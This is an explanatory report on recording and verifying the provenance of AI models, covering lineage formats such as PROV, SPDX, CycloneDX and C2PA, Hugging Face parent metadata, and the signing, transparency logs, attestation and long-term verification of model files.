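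In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web, published PROV, a general model for describing where things come from. It has three basic terms. An *entity* is an object, such as a dataset or a set of weights. An *activity*, such as a training run, takes place over time, using some entities and generating others. An *agent* is a person, organization or program with some responsibility for an activity or an entity.

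Suppose the university lab in the invented case merges Clinic-7B with Tern-7B, which a company called Tern fine-tuned from Heron-7B. The lab calls the result Ward-7B, and fastquants publishes a 4-bit copy of it. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting patient letters on 1 March | A clinic's records | Letters snapshot, 2d9e | The clinic |
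| Training from scratch | Not disclosed | Heron-7B, 8b31 | Heron |
| Fine-tuning | Heron-7B, 8b31, and letters snapshot, 2d9e | Clinic-7B version 1.1, 64c1 | The lab |
| Fine-tuning | Heron-7B, 8b31, and undisclosed data | Tern-7B, e07a | Tern |
| Merging, 60% Clinic-7B and 40% Tern-7B | Clinic-7B, 64c1, and Tern-7B, e07a | Ward-7B, 59fc | The lab |
| Quantizing to 4 bits | Ward-7B, 59fc | 4-bit Ward-7B, c3d8 | fastquants |

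In PROV's own notation, without the optional details, the merge takes six statements:

```
used(merge, clinic-7b-64c1)
used(merge, tern-7b-e07a)
wasGeneratedBy(ward-7b-59fc, merge)
wasDerivedFrom(ward-7b-59fc, clinic-7b-64c1)
wasDerivedFrom(ward-7b-59fc, tern-7b-e07a)
wasAssociatedWith(merge, lab)
```

PROV deliberately separates use from derivation, so the two derivation statements are not redundant. If a training run reads a test set only to measure its progress, the run has used the test set, but the weights don't derive from it. An auditor who suspects that a model learned its test questions in training needs this distinction.

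An auditor with the file c3d8 can follow the links back to the letters. If the clinic withdraws the letters, the same links lead forward to Clinic-7B, Ward-7B and the 4-bit copy. They can't show that Tern-7B was trained without the letters, because Tern hasn't disclosed its data. Recording "not disclosed" is still more useful than leaving a blank, which could also mean that there was no data to list.

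PROV also lets an author group statements into a bundle and record who made them. In this example, the last row comes from fastquants and the merge row comes from the lab, and an auditor may trust one more than the other. PROV does not require hashes, so a valid record can identify every model by name alone.

### What a bare name leaves out

Suppose the lab discovers that the March export included letters from patients who had refused consent. It retrains Clinic-7B without those letters and publishes the result as version 2.0 under the same name. If the merge record contains the hash 64c1, the auditor can tell that Ward-7B descends from the faulty version. The name "Clinic-7B" alone would not identify which version was used.

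Hashes also connect records made by people who have never been in contact. The lab's record lists 59fc as an output and the fastquants record lists it as an input, so software can join the two records. Joining records by name is much less reliable, as Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*. They collected the metadata of 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets in July 2024 and tried to map how the models were related.

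In 16,477 cases, a developer had given the parent model's name without the account. "roberta-base" usually means Facebook's language model, but 39 other models had the same name. More than 5,600 models were called "ppo-LunarLander-v2". The researchers had to assume the developer meant the most popular model of that name. They also found 596 renamed models, which older references no longer matched.

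Hugging Face gives every repository a unique internal ID, but the researchers found nobody using one to cite a parent. Citing the ID would solve the problem of renamed repositories, though it would not distinguish version 1.1 of Clinic-7B from version 2.0, because the ID identifies the repository and not its contents.

### What the main formats can state

Software security has produced several formats for this kind of record, and their maintainers have extended some of them to AI.

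in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) describe how a build system produced a file. An in-toto attestation lists the output files with their hashes and then makes a statement about them. SLSA's provenance format is one such statement. It gives the type of build, its parameters, the inputs and the system that ran it. For Clinic-7B, the build would be the fine-tuning run, and the inputs would include Heron-7B, the letters and the training code.

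in-toto can also check a whole sequence of steps. The project's owner publishes a list of the steps and who may carry out each one, and software checks that the files leaving one step have the same hashes as those entering the next. SLSA is less strict about inputs, since it asks only for a best effort at listing them all. It also puts models, datasets and software libraries in one list, so the publisher has to label which entry is the parent model.

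SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) began as a format for software bills of materials, which list a program's components. SPDX (2024), the specification for version 3.0.1, also covers AI models and datasets. Typed relationships connect the entries. "Trained on" and "tested on" are separate types, a distinction much like the one PROV makes between derivation and use. According to SPDX's description of its data model, a build entry can hold the parameters, start and end times, environment variables and a hash of the configuration.

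SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 in January, for testing only. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, reports that the candidate expands the relationship types from 59 to 76 and updates the AI and dataset parts, and that a second candidate is planned. ISO (2026) has put version 3.0 to a ballot as a draft international standard. An auditor may therefore find records in several versions, and software written for 3.0 may not recognize the newer relationships.

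CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, is another bill-of-materials format. Ecma International published version 1.7 as *Standard ECMA-424* in December 2025. A model's entry can include a "pedigree" that lists its ancestors. Each ancestor is a full entry that can include its own hash. In its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, OWASP CycloneDX asks developers to record fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters in the pedigree.

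The guide also gives each quantized file in a repository its own identifier, made from the repository name, the commit and the file name. This would distinguish the full-precision and 4-bit models that the *Pramana* project put in one repository. But the guide's example pedigree identifies the parent, Meta's Llama 3.2, only by repository name, without a commit or hash. Another sample identifier contains a commit hash with 39 digits instead of 40. Developers who copy these examples will produce records that look complete but don't specify exactly which version of the parent was used.

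OWASP CycloneDX scheduled version 2.0 for fall 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. In this version, a record would list the method, tool, confidence, evidence, date and author for each conclusion, and two parties could record opposing conclusions side by side. This would suit disputes such as the one over Huawei's Pangu model, where the record's author would have to take a side if there were only a single "parent" field.

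C2PA is an industry coalition whose Content Credentials, signed records of a file's history, are best known from photographs and video. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies them to models, with each model's credential listing its "ingredients" and their hashes. A fine-tune or an adapter has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. If a developer publishes training checkpoints, each one's credential lists the previous checkpoint and the training data, so users can trace two later releases back to the checkpoint they share.

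The guidance has no instructions for merges or quantized copies, and it leaves ensembles (several models that produce an output together) for later. The hashes in its sample code are presumably placeholders, because the same value appears for a model's structure, parameters and training data, and is labeled SHA-1 in one place and SHA-256 in others. C2PA (2026) updated the main specification to version 2.3 in January, but the guidance for models dates from version 2.2. A newer C2PA feature, the AI disclosure, includes a model's provenance in the credential of content the model produced.

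The table compares what each format has room for. The last row shows the metadata that Hugging Face collects from uploaders.

| Format | Parent's hash | Data's hash | Process | Environment | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA record in in-toto | In the list of inputs | In the same list | Build type and parameters | Identity of the build system, with other details optional | In the envelope around the record |
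| SPDX 3.0 | On the parent's entry | On the dataset's entry | Build parameters, and training details as text | Environment variables | Needs a separate signature |
| CycloneDX 1.7 | On the ancestor's entry | On the dataset's entry, if it has one | A "formulation" that describes the steps | Software and hardware entries | Optional, inside the record |
| C2PA | On the ingredient | On the ingredient | Little specific to training | Optional statement about the software and devices | Always present |
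| Hugging Face metadata | No field | No field | One of four relation types | No field | None |

All four formats could hold the Ward-7B lineage, though in C2PA the lab would have to decide how to represent the merge. The main difference in practice is therefore how carefully someone fills in the record. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a prototype from Ghent University and the research centre imec, fills it in automatically. Its training platform collects the datasets, model details and environment during the run, then issues a signed bill of materials. This record can be more trustworthy than one the developer writes from memory, but only for training on such a platform.

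### The G7's minimum contents

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum contents for AI bills of materials. The list is voluntary and adds to the minimum for ordinary software, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), an announcement by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the G7 list will probably change as AI develops.

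The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group asks for a bill of materials that gives the model's name, version, producer, identifier and hash, a hash of each dataset, and the signature of whoever wrote the bill. It lists the bill's author separately from the model's producer, so an auditor can see when fastquants is describing the lab's work. It also asks at what stage the author wrote the bill. A bill written during the training run is better evidence of the inputs than one reconstructed from the finished files.

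The treatment of lineage is weaker. There is no model field for a parent's hash, and the free-text description gives information about the parent as an example of what to include. A careful author could give the parent its own entry, with a hash, and link the two models using the general field for one component that derives from another. But the model entries are for models that the AI system uses, and a finished system doesn't use Heron-7B, so many authors will probably leave it out.

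The hash fields are also loosely defined. The model hash may cover the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts", and an author who lacks the file can enter "unknown". The dataset hash covers "the dataset file", which doesn't suit a collection of millions of files. A publisher can fix both problems by publishing a manifest and using its root hash.

### What Hugging Face records

On Hugging Face, an uploader can declare a model's parent in the optional base_model field. The hub turns the entry into a tag with the type of relation and the parent's name, so a fine-tune's tag begins "base_model:finetune:". Software can collect these tags and draw a family tree of models, as Laufer and colleagues did.

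Their tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 shows why errors in some models' records matter more than errors in others. The base model had 18 direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the 18 had children, and both were fine-tunes, so most of the tree's 146 derivatives descend from those two. An error in either fine-tune's record would misplace a whole branch, while an error in a quantized copy's record would usually affect only that copy.

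Before the tags were introduced, the metadata had no standard way to show whether a child model was a fine-tune or a quantized copy. Stalnaker and colleagues, who collected their data in 2024 during that period, also found 1,416 entries that listed a model as a training dataset. Some uploaders may have used the wrong field, while others may have trained on the listed model's outputs, a connection that the current relation types still don't cover.

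Creation dates on Hugging Face don't always show whether a parent model is older than its child. The hub began recording these dates on March 2, 2022, and gave every earlier model that date, so an auditor can't use them to order two models from before then. The commit history may go back further, but whoever makes a commit can set its date. Even an accurate creation date shows only when the repository appeared on the hub, and the developer may have trained the model long before.

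The model card is often a poor substitute for the missing fields. Laufer and colleagues found that when a parent model and its child both had cards, the child's was about half as long on average, a drop of some 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A fine-tuning program can correctly fill in the parent's name and the settings, but not where the user's data came from.

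When a model doesn't declare its parent, guessing the parent from similar metadata is risky. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of the same parent had more similar metadata, on average, than either had to the parent, so the closest match may be a sibling. Comparing weights is a better test of parentage.

### How many declarations are missing or wrong

Stalnaker and colleagues examined 760,460 models and found that only 117,245 (15.4%) had a declared parent and only 9.9% had a declared training dataset. Some of the models without a declared parent have none, but many are probably derivatives, since fine-tuning is much cheaper than training from scratch.

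Some of the declarations are clearly wrong. Of about 127,000 declared links, 675 listed a model as its own parent. Nine longer loops made each model an ancestor of the others. Another 2,501 declarations, about 2%, named a parent that the researchers could not find. Some of these may be correct, since the owner may have deleted the parent or made it private, or the parent may be on another site. One model listed the same parent 64 times, which suggests that the hub did little to check what uploaders entered.

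The self-references and untraceable parents together make up about 2.5% of links. This figure is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because the researchers could only detect declarations that were impossible or named a parent they couldn't trace. If an uploader names Heron-7B as the parent but started from Tern-7B, the entry looks valid. Finding that error requires comparing the weights, which neither Stalnaker et al. nor Laufer et al. did.

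Small error rates add up along a chain. Stalnaker and colleagues traced 53,151 chains from a root model to a final descendant and found an average length of 6.2 models, a median of four and a maximum of 40. If each link were correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of six models would be entirely correct only 77% of the time. In more than 80% of the chains, the owner of the last model had made none of the others, so usually no single person could confirm the whole history.

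Popular models aren't always better documented. An OpenAI image model with 5.8 million downloads, clip-vit-large-patch14-336, had an almost empty model card. Hugging Face's staff wrote the cards for two Microsoft models because the developers hadn't. The hub's API couldn't reach 7,258 cards, nearly always because users first had to accept the owner's terms, so the researchers collected them by other means. An automated audit that skips such models will tend to miss parent models from large companies such as Meta and Google.

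### How licences change along a chain

If a model's record names its parent, an auditor can compare their licences. Laufer and colleagues did this for 320,065 parent-child links and found that the licences differed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. Licences changed towards permissive terms consistently enough that a single ordering of the 20 most common ones matched 84% of the changes.

Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence label, the label was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Someone who reads only the child's label would not know about the restrictions.

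Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. But upload templates that fill in a permissive licence by default could produce the same pattern, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations. Not every licence change is a breach either, since some licences allow derivatives to have different terms.

A licence can also permit one type of relation and prohibit another. Stalnaker and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama 3 licence, which permitted fine-tuning but not using the model's outputs to train a competitor. If a record names Llama 3 as a parent without specifying the relation, a lawyer cannot tell which rule applies.

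Many models and datasets have no licence label to compare. In the same study, only 37.8% of models and 27.6% of datasets had a licence that software could read. A missing tag doesn't prove that a model has no licence. One of the researchers checked 100 of the most downloaded models without a licence tag by hand and found a licence elsewhere for 16, including nine on a linked GitHub page.

### How one laboratory records its stages

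Inside a single organization, software can record lineage automatically. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute in China, describes a system built for a project that adapted DeepSeek's V4 models to operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and resource allocation. It covers five stages:

1. Continued pre-training, in which the model learns from more text about the field.
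2. Supervised fine-tuning on worked examples.
3. Conversion of the weights to Hugging Face's format.
4. Deployment on a server.
5. Evaluation on benchmarks.

When a stage finishes, the software writes a manifest with the paths the stage used, its main settings and the stage before it. In this system, a manifest needn't list file hashes. The software saves one copy in the same folder as the output, such as converted weights, and another in a central registry, a set of JSON files that needs no database. If the registry is unavailable, or someone moves the weights to another team, the local copy still shows where the weights came from.

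The deployment script reads the manifest in the weights folder and writes a new one that links those weights to the server's address and the name users see. This prevents a common confusion when a team replaces the weights behind a server without changing its name or address. The evaluation software then adds the full history to the benchmark results, but only if the person running the evaluation supplies the deployment manifest. Without it, the software still produces scores, but nobody can trace them automatically to particular weights.

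The system also grades each link by the strength of its evidence. The best grade, "exact_manifest", means the later stage read the earlier stage's manifest directly. The next, "path_match", means one stage loaded its checkpoint from the folder where another saved one. A third grade, for evidence from log files, is reserved for future use, and "missing" means there isn't enough information. Few published records include this kind of grading, which helps an auditor decide which links to check first.

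The link between continued pre-training and fine-tuning relies on matching checkpoint paths. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V4-Flash directly gave a score of 48.73% on a test of whether the model sets up problems correctly. Fine-tuning the checkpoint from continued pre-training, with the same data and settings, raised the score to 59.39%. If someone had overwritten that checkpoint between the two stages, the paths would still match, but the gain would have come from different weights.

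Nothing suggests that this happened, but a hash would rule it out, and *SLAI T-Rex* doesn't list one among its manifest fields. The fine-tuning software could hash the checkpoint as it loads it and compare the result with a hash from the earlier stage. This is practical even for the larger V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 3.2 terabytes, which one process reading 2 gigabytes a second could hash in about 27 minutes. Several processes could split the files and finish sooner.

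The laboratory can also register older runs from their surviving configuration files and checkpoints. This is better than leaving them out, but a manifest written months later can contain only what those files still show. Such a manifest should include both the date it was written and the date of the run.

### What to record at each fork or re-upload

Anyone who publishes a copy or derivative should record its parents, the process and the resulting files. The details depend on what they did.

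| What the publisher did | Inputs to identify by hash | Process to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Re-uploaded a model unchanged | Every file in the original | The source repository, its full commit hash and the download date |
| Fine-tuned a model | The base model, the data manifest and the training code | Settings, random seed, software versions and hardware |
| Trained an adapter | The same, including the base model's tokenizer and chat template | The same, with the adapter's width and the layers it changes |
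| Merged models | Every parent | The method, the share or layers from each parent, and which one supplied the tokenizer and configuration |
| Quantized a model | The source weights and any sample data used to choose the rounding | The tool, its version and all settings |
| Converted the file format | The source weights | The tool, its version and any tensors it renamed or reordered |

Some quantization methods run sample text through the model to find out which weights need the most precision. A 4-bit copy can therefore depend on a dataset that its parent model never used, and this dependency is easy to forget.

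An unchanged re-upload needs a record linking it to the original because its commit hash is normally different. Hugging Face has no relation type for an exact copy, so the uploader has to state in the model card that the model is one. A list of file hashes lets readers confirm this if they can get the original's hashes from another source.

The publisher should still fill in the base_model field, since the hub's family trees depend on it, and put the parent's full commit hash in the card or a separate file. Copies of the parent's provenance record and licence are also worth including, because links to them stop working if the parent's owner deletes the repository. Where the publisher doesn't know something, such as the base model's training data, they should write "unknown" in the record and name whoever might know. Whoever signs the record should first add the hashes of the finished files,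 so that the signature covers those files as well as the account of their origin.

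## Signing the record and keeping signatures verifiable

The main format for signing a finished model is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single signature that can cover a release's weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets. The signature is a separate file, so it works with any model format and leaves the model's files unchanged.

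### From files to a signature

If the lab in the invented case signs Clinic-7B through Sigstore, an open-source signing service, there are six steps:

1. The software hashes every file in the release, usually with SHA-256.
2. It lists each path and hash in a manifest, written as an in-toto statement.
3. It puts the manifest in an envelope and signs it with a private key. The signature covers the whole list, so nobody can swap in a file from another signed release.
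4. It records the signature in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. A transparency log is a public, append-only list in which others can detect later deletion or alteration.
5. It saves the envelope, the signer's certificate and the log's proof of the entry in one small file, which the lab publishes beside the model.
6. The hospital's software checks the signature, the signer's identity and the log's proof. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares them with the manifest.

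Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing and verification on IBM's Granite 3.2 2B. Verification succeeded at first and failed after the tester deleted the configuration file. The tester had signed IBM's model with their own account, which Sigstore allows. A valid signature is therefore little use unless the user knows whose signature to expect. The attacker who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could also have signed the malware, and it would have passed a check against the attacker's own account.

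Users can also tell the software to skip some paths, but the signature then doesn't protect them. IBM's instructions reasonably skip two paths that contain Git's own data and settings.

### What the log adds

Rekor arranges its entries in a hash tree and regularly signs the root, which together with the tree's size forms a checkpoint. In a log of a billion entries, proving that one is included takes about 30 hashes. Rekor can also prove that a new checkpoint only adds entries to an older one. The log receives hashes and certificates, not weights, so a company can log a private model.

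A dishonest log operator could still show the hospital one version of the log and the lab another. To prevent this split view, independent "witnesses" check that each log checkpoint extends the last one they saw, then add their own signatures. The hospital can refuse any log checkpoint without enough witness signatures.

### Keys, certificates and accounts

OMS accepts three main kinds of signing identity.

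| | Long-lived key | Certificate from an authority | Sigstore certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | The private key, for years | The private key, until the certificate expires | The account or build system that requests the certificate |
| How users learn whose key it is | From the publisher directly | The authority vouches for the name | Sigstore checks the login and puts the account name in the certificate |
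| What happens after a theft | The thief can sign until users stop trusting the key | The thief can sign until the authority revokes the certificate and users notice | The thief can sign until the owner recovers the account, but each signature enters the log |
| Works without an outside service | Yes | Yes, apart from checks for revoked certificates | Verification can, but signing can't |

Sigstore's software creates a key for one signature and then discards it. On the public service, the certificate lasts about ten minutes. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

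According to the manual for *model-signing 1.1.1*, the OMS software, the account can belong to a build system instead of a person, and the certificate can name that system and the workflow file that ran. This is better evidence than an employee's email address, because an auditor can read the workflow. The manual also covers keys stored in dedicated hardware, a sensible choice for a lab whose training machines have no internet connection.

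NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes a certificate-based system in which users download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NVIDIA's services. An intruder who controlled all those services could replace all three, and verification would still succeed. Users can guard against this by saving the certificate on first use and investigating any unexpected change to it.

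### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer hashed, and that the signer had access to a particular key or account. It doesn't show that the signer made the model. In NVIDIA's own example, NVIDIA signed a build of Meta's Llama 3.1. A signature also doesn't show that the model behaves safely, since a publisher can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one.

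Like the hospital, many users have someone else's 4-bit copy of a signed original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that people who run models on their own computers usually use such copies, and that a quantizer's signature doesn't link the copy to the signed original.

Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to find out how often an outsider could repeat the quantization and get the same file. Of the 198 repositories with usable files, none recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings that their test required, so an outsider couldn't repeat the quantization from the published record alone.

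Liu and Tsai still reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories exactly, after supplying details that the model cards omitted, including a compiler setting that affects rounding. Someone who quantizes a model could therefore make the quantized copy checkable by signing a manifest that includes the source weights' hash, the settings, the build environment and any calibration data.

### Turning signed claims into a deployment rule

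A signed manifest can also anchor claims about how the developer made the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) divides these into training claims and release claims. Training claims cover the datasets and their hashes, the code commit, the software environment, the hardware, and the start and end times. Release claims cover the file format, any code in the release, security scans, test results, and the permissions the model needs. The signer binds each set of claims to the model's hash so that nobody can reuse a good report for a different model.

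Tan and colleagues propose hashing some training details, such as the learning rate and random seed, instead of publishing them. This commits the developer to particular values, but an auditor can't check a hashed setting against a rule until the developer discloses it.

The claims become useful when a decision depends on them. Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate", software that every model must pass before it enters a trusted system. The gate checks the format, verifies the signatures and scans for malicious code. It then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the decision.

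In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing. If the team then loads the checkpoint in an isolated test environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate blocks it. Tan and colleagues haven't yet reported results, so it's unclear how often the gate would stop harmless models. Because so few models are signed, a strict signature requirement could send most downloads to quarantine.

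The Coalition for Secure AI suggests adopting signing in three stages. An organization first signs its files, then links each signature to those of the parent models, and finally adds structured claims that software can check against a deployment policy. The hospital's policy might accept Clinic-7B only if the lab has signed it, it is in a format that can't run code, and an evaluator the hospital trusts has signed a test report for the same root hash.

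The second stage works only if everyone in the chain signs, including re-uploaders like fastquants. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that organizations will need fallback rules for missing signatures. A fallback that silently accepts unsigned models would defeat the purpose of signing, because an attacker could leave out the signature.

### Checking a model every time it loads

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model just before it loads, since someone could alter the files after an earlier check. This can be slow for large models. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has only 1.6 billion parameters.

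Their system, Sentry, hashes the model's weights on the graphics card (GPU) once they are loaded. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines the hashes in a tree. The fastest version reads the weights in place and needs 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. Another version, which first copies the weights into one continuous stretch of memory, needs 8.6 gigabytes.

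The fastest version of Sentry was between 11 and 269 times as fast as a CPU. The largest speedup was for SHA-3, a newer hash function. The speedup for SHA-256 was smaller, at most about 52 times, because many CPUs have special instructions for it. Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than GPT2-XL, and Sentry supports only NVIDIA cards.

Sentry hashes the weights in memory, so its result can't be compared with the file hashes in an ordinary OMS manifest, and the publisher has to sign Sentry's hash as well. Sentry also doesn't cover the tokenizer or chat template, which never reach the GPU as weights.

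Training data poses another problem, because training software shuffles it and may mix items from several providers in one batch. An ordinary hash of the data would change with the order. Sentry instead hashes each item *x* to 64 bytes, treats the result as 32 numbers of 16 bits each, and adds up the corresponding numbers for all items:

*H* = *h*(*x*₁) + *h*(*x*₂) + … + *h*(*x*ₙ), with each number taken modulo 65,536

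Sentry keeps a running total of the item hashes for each provider and compares it with the provider's signed value after the last batch. The items can be processed in any order because addition gives the same total. To remove an item from the signed dataset, the provider subtracts its hash and signs the new total.

Data loading and checking together ran up to 27 times as fast as on an ordinary processor for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and up to 10 times as fast for HellaSwag, a set of short texts. With batches of 32 items, checking fell from 41% to 13% of the total time for the images and from 76% to 5% for the texts. Going from one provider to 128 added 15% to the checking time.

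The dataset check is weaker than an ordinary hash in several ways:

- It finishes only after the model has read all the data, so a mismatch means discarding the training done so far.
- As Gan and Ghodsi describe it, the hash covers an item's raw data but not its label, so an attacker could relabel the images unnoticed.
- Adding 65,536 copies of the same item leaves the total unchanged, because 65,536 times any number is zero modulo 65,536. Signing the number of items as well would expose this.
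- A 64-byte total is short for this kind of hash. In 2002 the cryptographer David Wagner published an attack on such sums that would take roughly 2⁴⁵ steps at this length, which is practical for an attacker who can alter many thousands of items. The Facebook design that Sentry follows normally uses 2,048 bytes.

Sentry is therefore a good way to detect accidental damage to a dataset, but a provider who expects a determined attacker should use a longer total and include the labels.

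### Reports signed by the processor

Sentry assumes that the machine running the check is honest. Hardware attestation is meant for cases where an auditor can't assume that. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, can't read or change. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs a report containing that hash. The program can add other values to the report, such as hashes of a dataset and of the weights it produced.

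An auditor checks the report's signature against a certificate from the chip maker and compares the program's hash with that of the published training code. If both checks pass, the auditor knows which program ran without trusting the developer's account. Gan and Ghodsi cite Atlas, a research system that uses Intel's version of this technology to record each step in producing a model, and note that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs also support protected computing.

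This moves the auditor's trust to the chip maker, which creates or certifies the keys and decides which processors count as secure. Anyone who extracts a key from one processor can sign false reports with it. In 2018 researchers extracted keys from Intel chips with an attack called Foreshadow. In 2025 another team extracted keys with equipment that cost under $1,000 and connected to the computer's memory. The second attack requires physical access to the machine, but a developer who wants to deceive an auditor usually owns or rents the machine. An attestation from a computer in an independent data centre is therefore stronger evidence than one from the developer's own building.

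Even a genuine report identifies the program and its inputs only by their hashes. If the lab runs a trustworthy program on a dataset that includes the letters of patients who refused consent, the report will still be correct.

### Who signs models now

NVIDIA says it has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and it marks them with a "Signed" badge. It signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't protect against changes made between training and signing. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* reports that the company signs every Granite 4.0 checkpoint on Hugging Face, though IBM's verification page still calls model signing experimental. Red Hat signs a packaged version of a Granite model with the same kind of key it uses for its other products.

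There appears to be no public count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face. The hub lets users sign Git commits, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that it had no stated policy on signing. A signed commit protects the weights less well than an OMS signature, because it covers them through Git's SHA-1 hashes, while OMS signs their SHA-256 hashes directly.

An auditor should therefore expect most models to be unsigned and shouldn't treat a missing signature as suspicious in itself unless the publisher normally signs. For example, a Granite 4.0 checkpoint without IBM's signature needs an explanation.

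Hubs could help by checking signatures when someone uploads a model. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) note that hubs don't show whether an uploaded model matches what its developer trained. They recommend checking signatures at upload, before deployment and whenever someone uses the model to make a new one.

### Stolen accounts, false records and old versions

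A thief with the lab's private key can sign a malicious Clinic-7B that passes every check. The lab then has to tell users to stop trusting the key, and unless something proves when each signature was made, they must also stop trusting the lab's genuine signatures. Sigstore removes the long-lived key, but a thief who gets into the lab's account can still obtain a valid certificate. If that happens, the lab can use the dates in the log to identify the suspect period, and users can reject signatures from that period while still trusting earlier ones.

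In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, the attackers changed the software inside the company's build system, and SolarWinds then signed it in the normal way. The Coalition for Secure AI mistakenly gives the attack as an example of a leaked signing key. Short-lived certificates wouldn't have prevented it, but comparing the software's hash with that of a second, independent build might have exposed the change.

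Sigstore presents the log as protection against a dishonest employee passing off new models as the company's own. This protection depends on someone checking the log, which makes signatures visible but can't prevent them. The lab should run a program that searches the log for its accounts and alerts staff to any signature that doesn't match a planned release. An auditor can ask to see the alerts to confirm that the lab is monitoring the log.

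Key management doesn't help when a publisher deliberately signs a false record. The Coalition for Secure AI says users should trust that signer less in future. The loss of trust may deter NVIDIA or a university, but it does little to deter the owner of an anonymous account like fastquants, who can open another one. It also works only if someone discovers the lie, which requires testing the model or the training run.

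If a hub keeps serving Clinic-7B version 1.1 after the lab publishes version 2.0, the old signature still passes. The lab can guard against this by signing a short notice that gives the current version's root hash and expires after, say, a week. The hospital's software then treats a model as current only if its root hash matches an unexpired notice. The Update Framework, which Sigstore uses to distribute its own trusted keys, works this way. OMS has no built-in notice, so publishers have to provide one separately.

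### Making signatures outlast their algorithms

A signature can be trusted only while its algorithm remains unbroken. If someone breaks the algorithm in 2034, they can forge the lab's signature on any file and date it 2026. Trail of Bits, a security company that helped Sigstore support more algorithms, points out in *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) that products may stay in use for 20 years while their signatures may become untrustworthy within ten.

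A trusted timestamp deals with this. The lab sends the hash of its signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the date and signs both. Suppose the authority uses a different algorithm that is still secure in 2034. The forger can produce a false signature but can't get a 2026 timestamp for it, so the auditor can accept the genuine signature and reject the forgery.

The timestamp's algorithm will also become weak eventually. Before that happens, the archive gets a new timestamp that covers the manifest, the original signature and the first timestamp, and it repeats this as often as necessary. If the hash function is weakening, the archive also has to hash all the model files again with a new function. A new timestamp on the old hashes wouldn't help, because an attacker might by then be able to make a different file with the same hash.

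The lab could also sign the release again with a newer algorithm. This is simpler for users, who need only the newest signature, but the lab must first check the files against the original signature or it may sign an altered copy. If the lab has closed, an archive can instead sign a statement that it verified the lab's signature on a certain date, but the auditor then has to trust the archive.

A copy of the log is a useful backup. If the hospital saved a checkpoint of the log in 2026, it can later use hashes alone to confirm that the lab's entry was already there, even if nobody can trust the log's signature any more.

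### The move to post-quantum algorithms

By default, Sigstore signs with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, using the P-256 curve and SHA-256. According to Trail of Bits, users could also choose other curves or the older RSA algorithm as of January 2026. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break all of these signature algorithms. The US standards agency NIST has therefore standardized post-quantum signature algorithms, including ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, that should resist such computers.

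Until recently, there seemed to be enough time to replace the older signature algorithms. Sigstore (2025) cited a NIST draft that would discourage their use by 2030 and prohibit it by 2035. Sigstore planned to let users experiment with ML-DSA first, and to change its public service once a well-tested implementation was available in the programming language it uses.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that makes this more urgent. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses are mathematical, pose no immediate threat to the public, and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, with critical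 systems finishing earlier.

The statement names no algorithms, so it gives no basis for saying that ECDSA, RSA or any other signature scheme is broken. Auditors have no reason to reject existing model signatures because of it. But it weakens the case for waiting for a published attack before renewing timestamps. The two companies are withholding their methods, and someone else could find the same weaknesses and not announce them.

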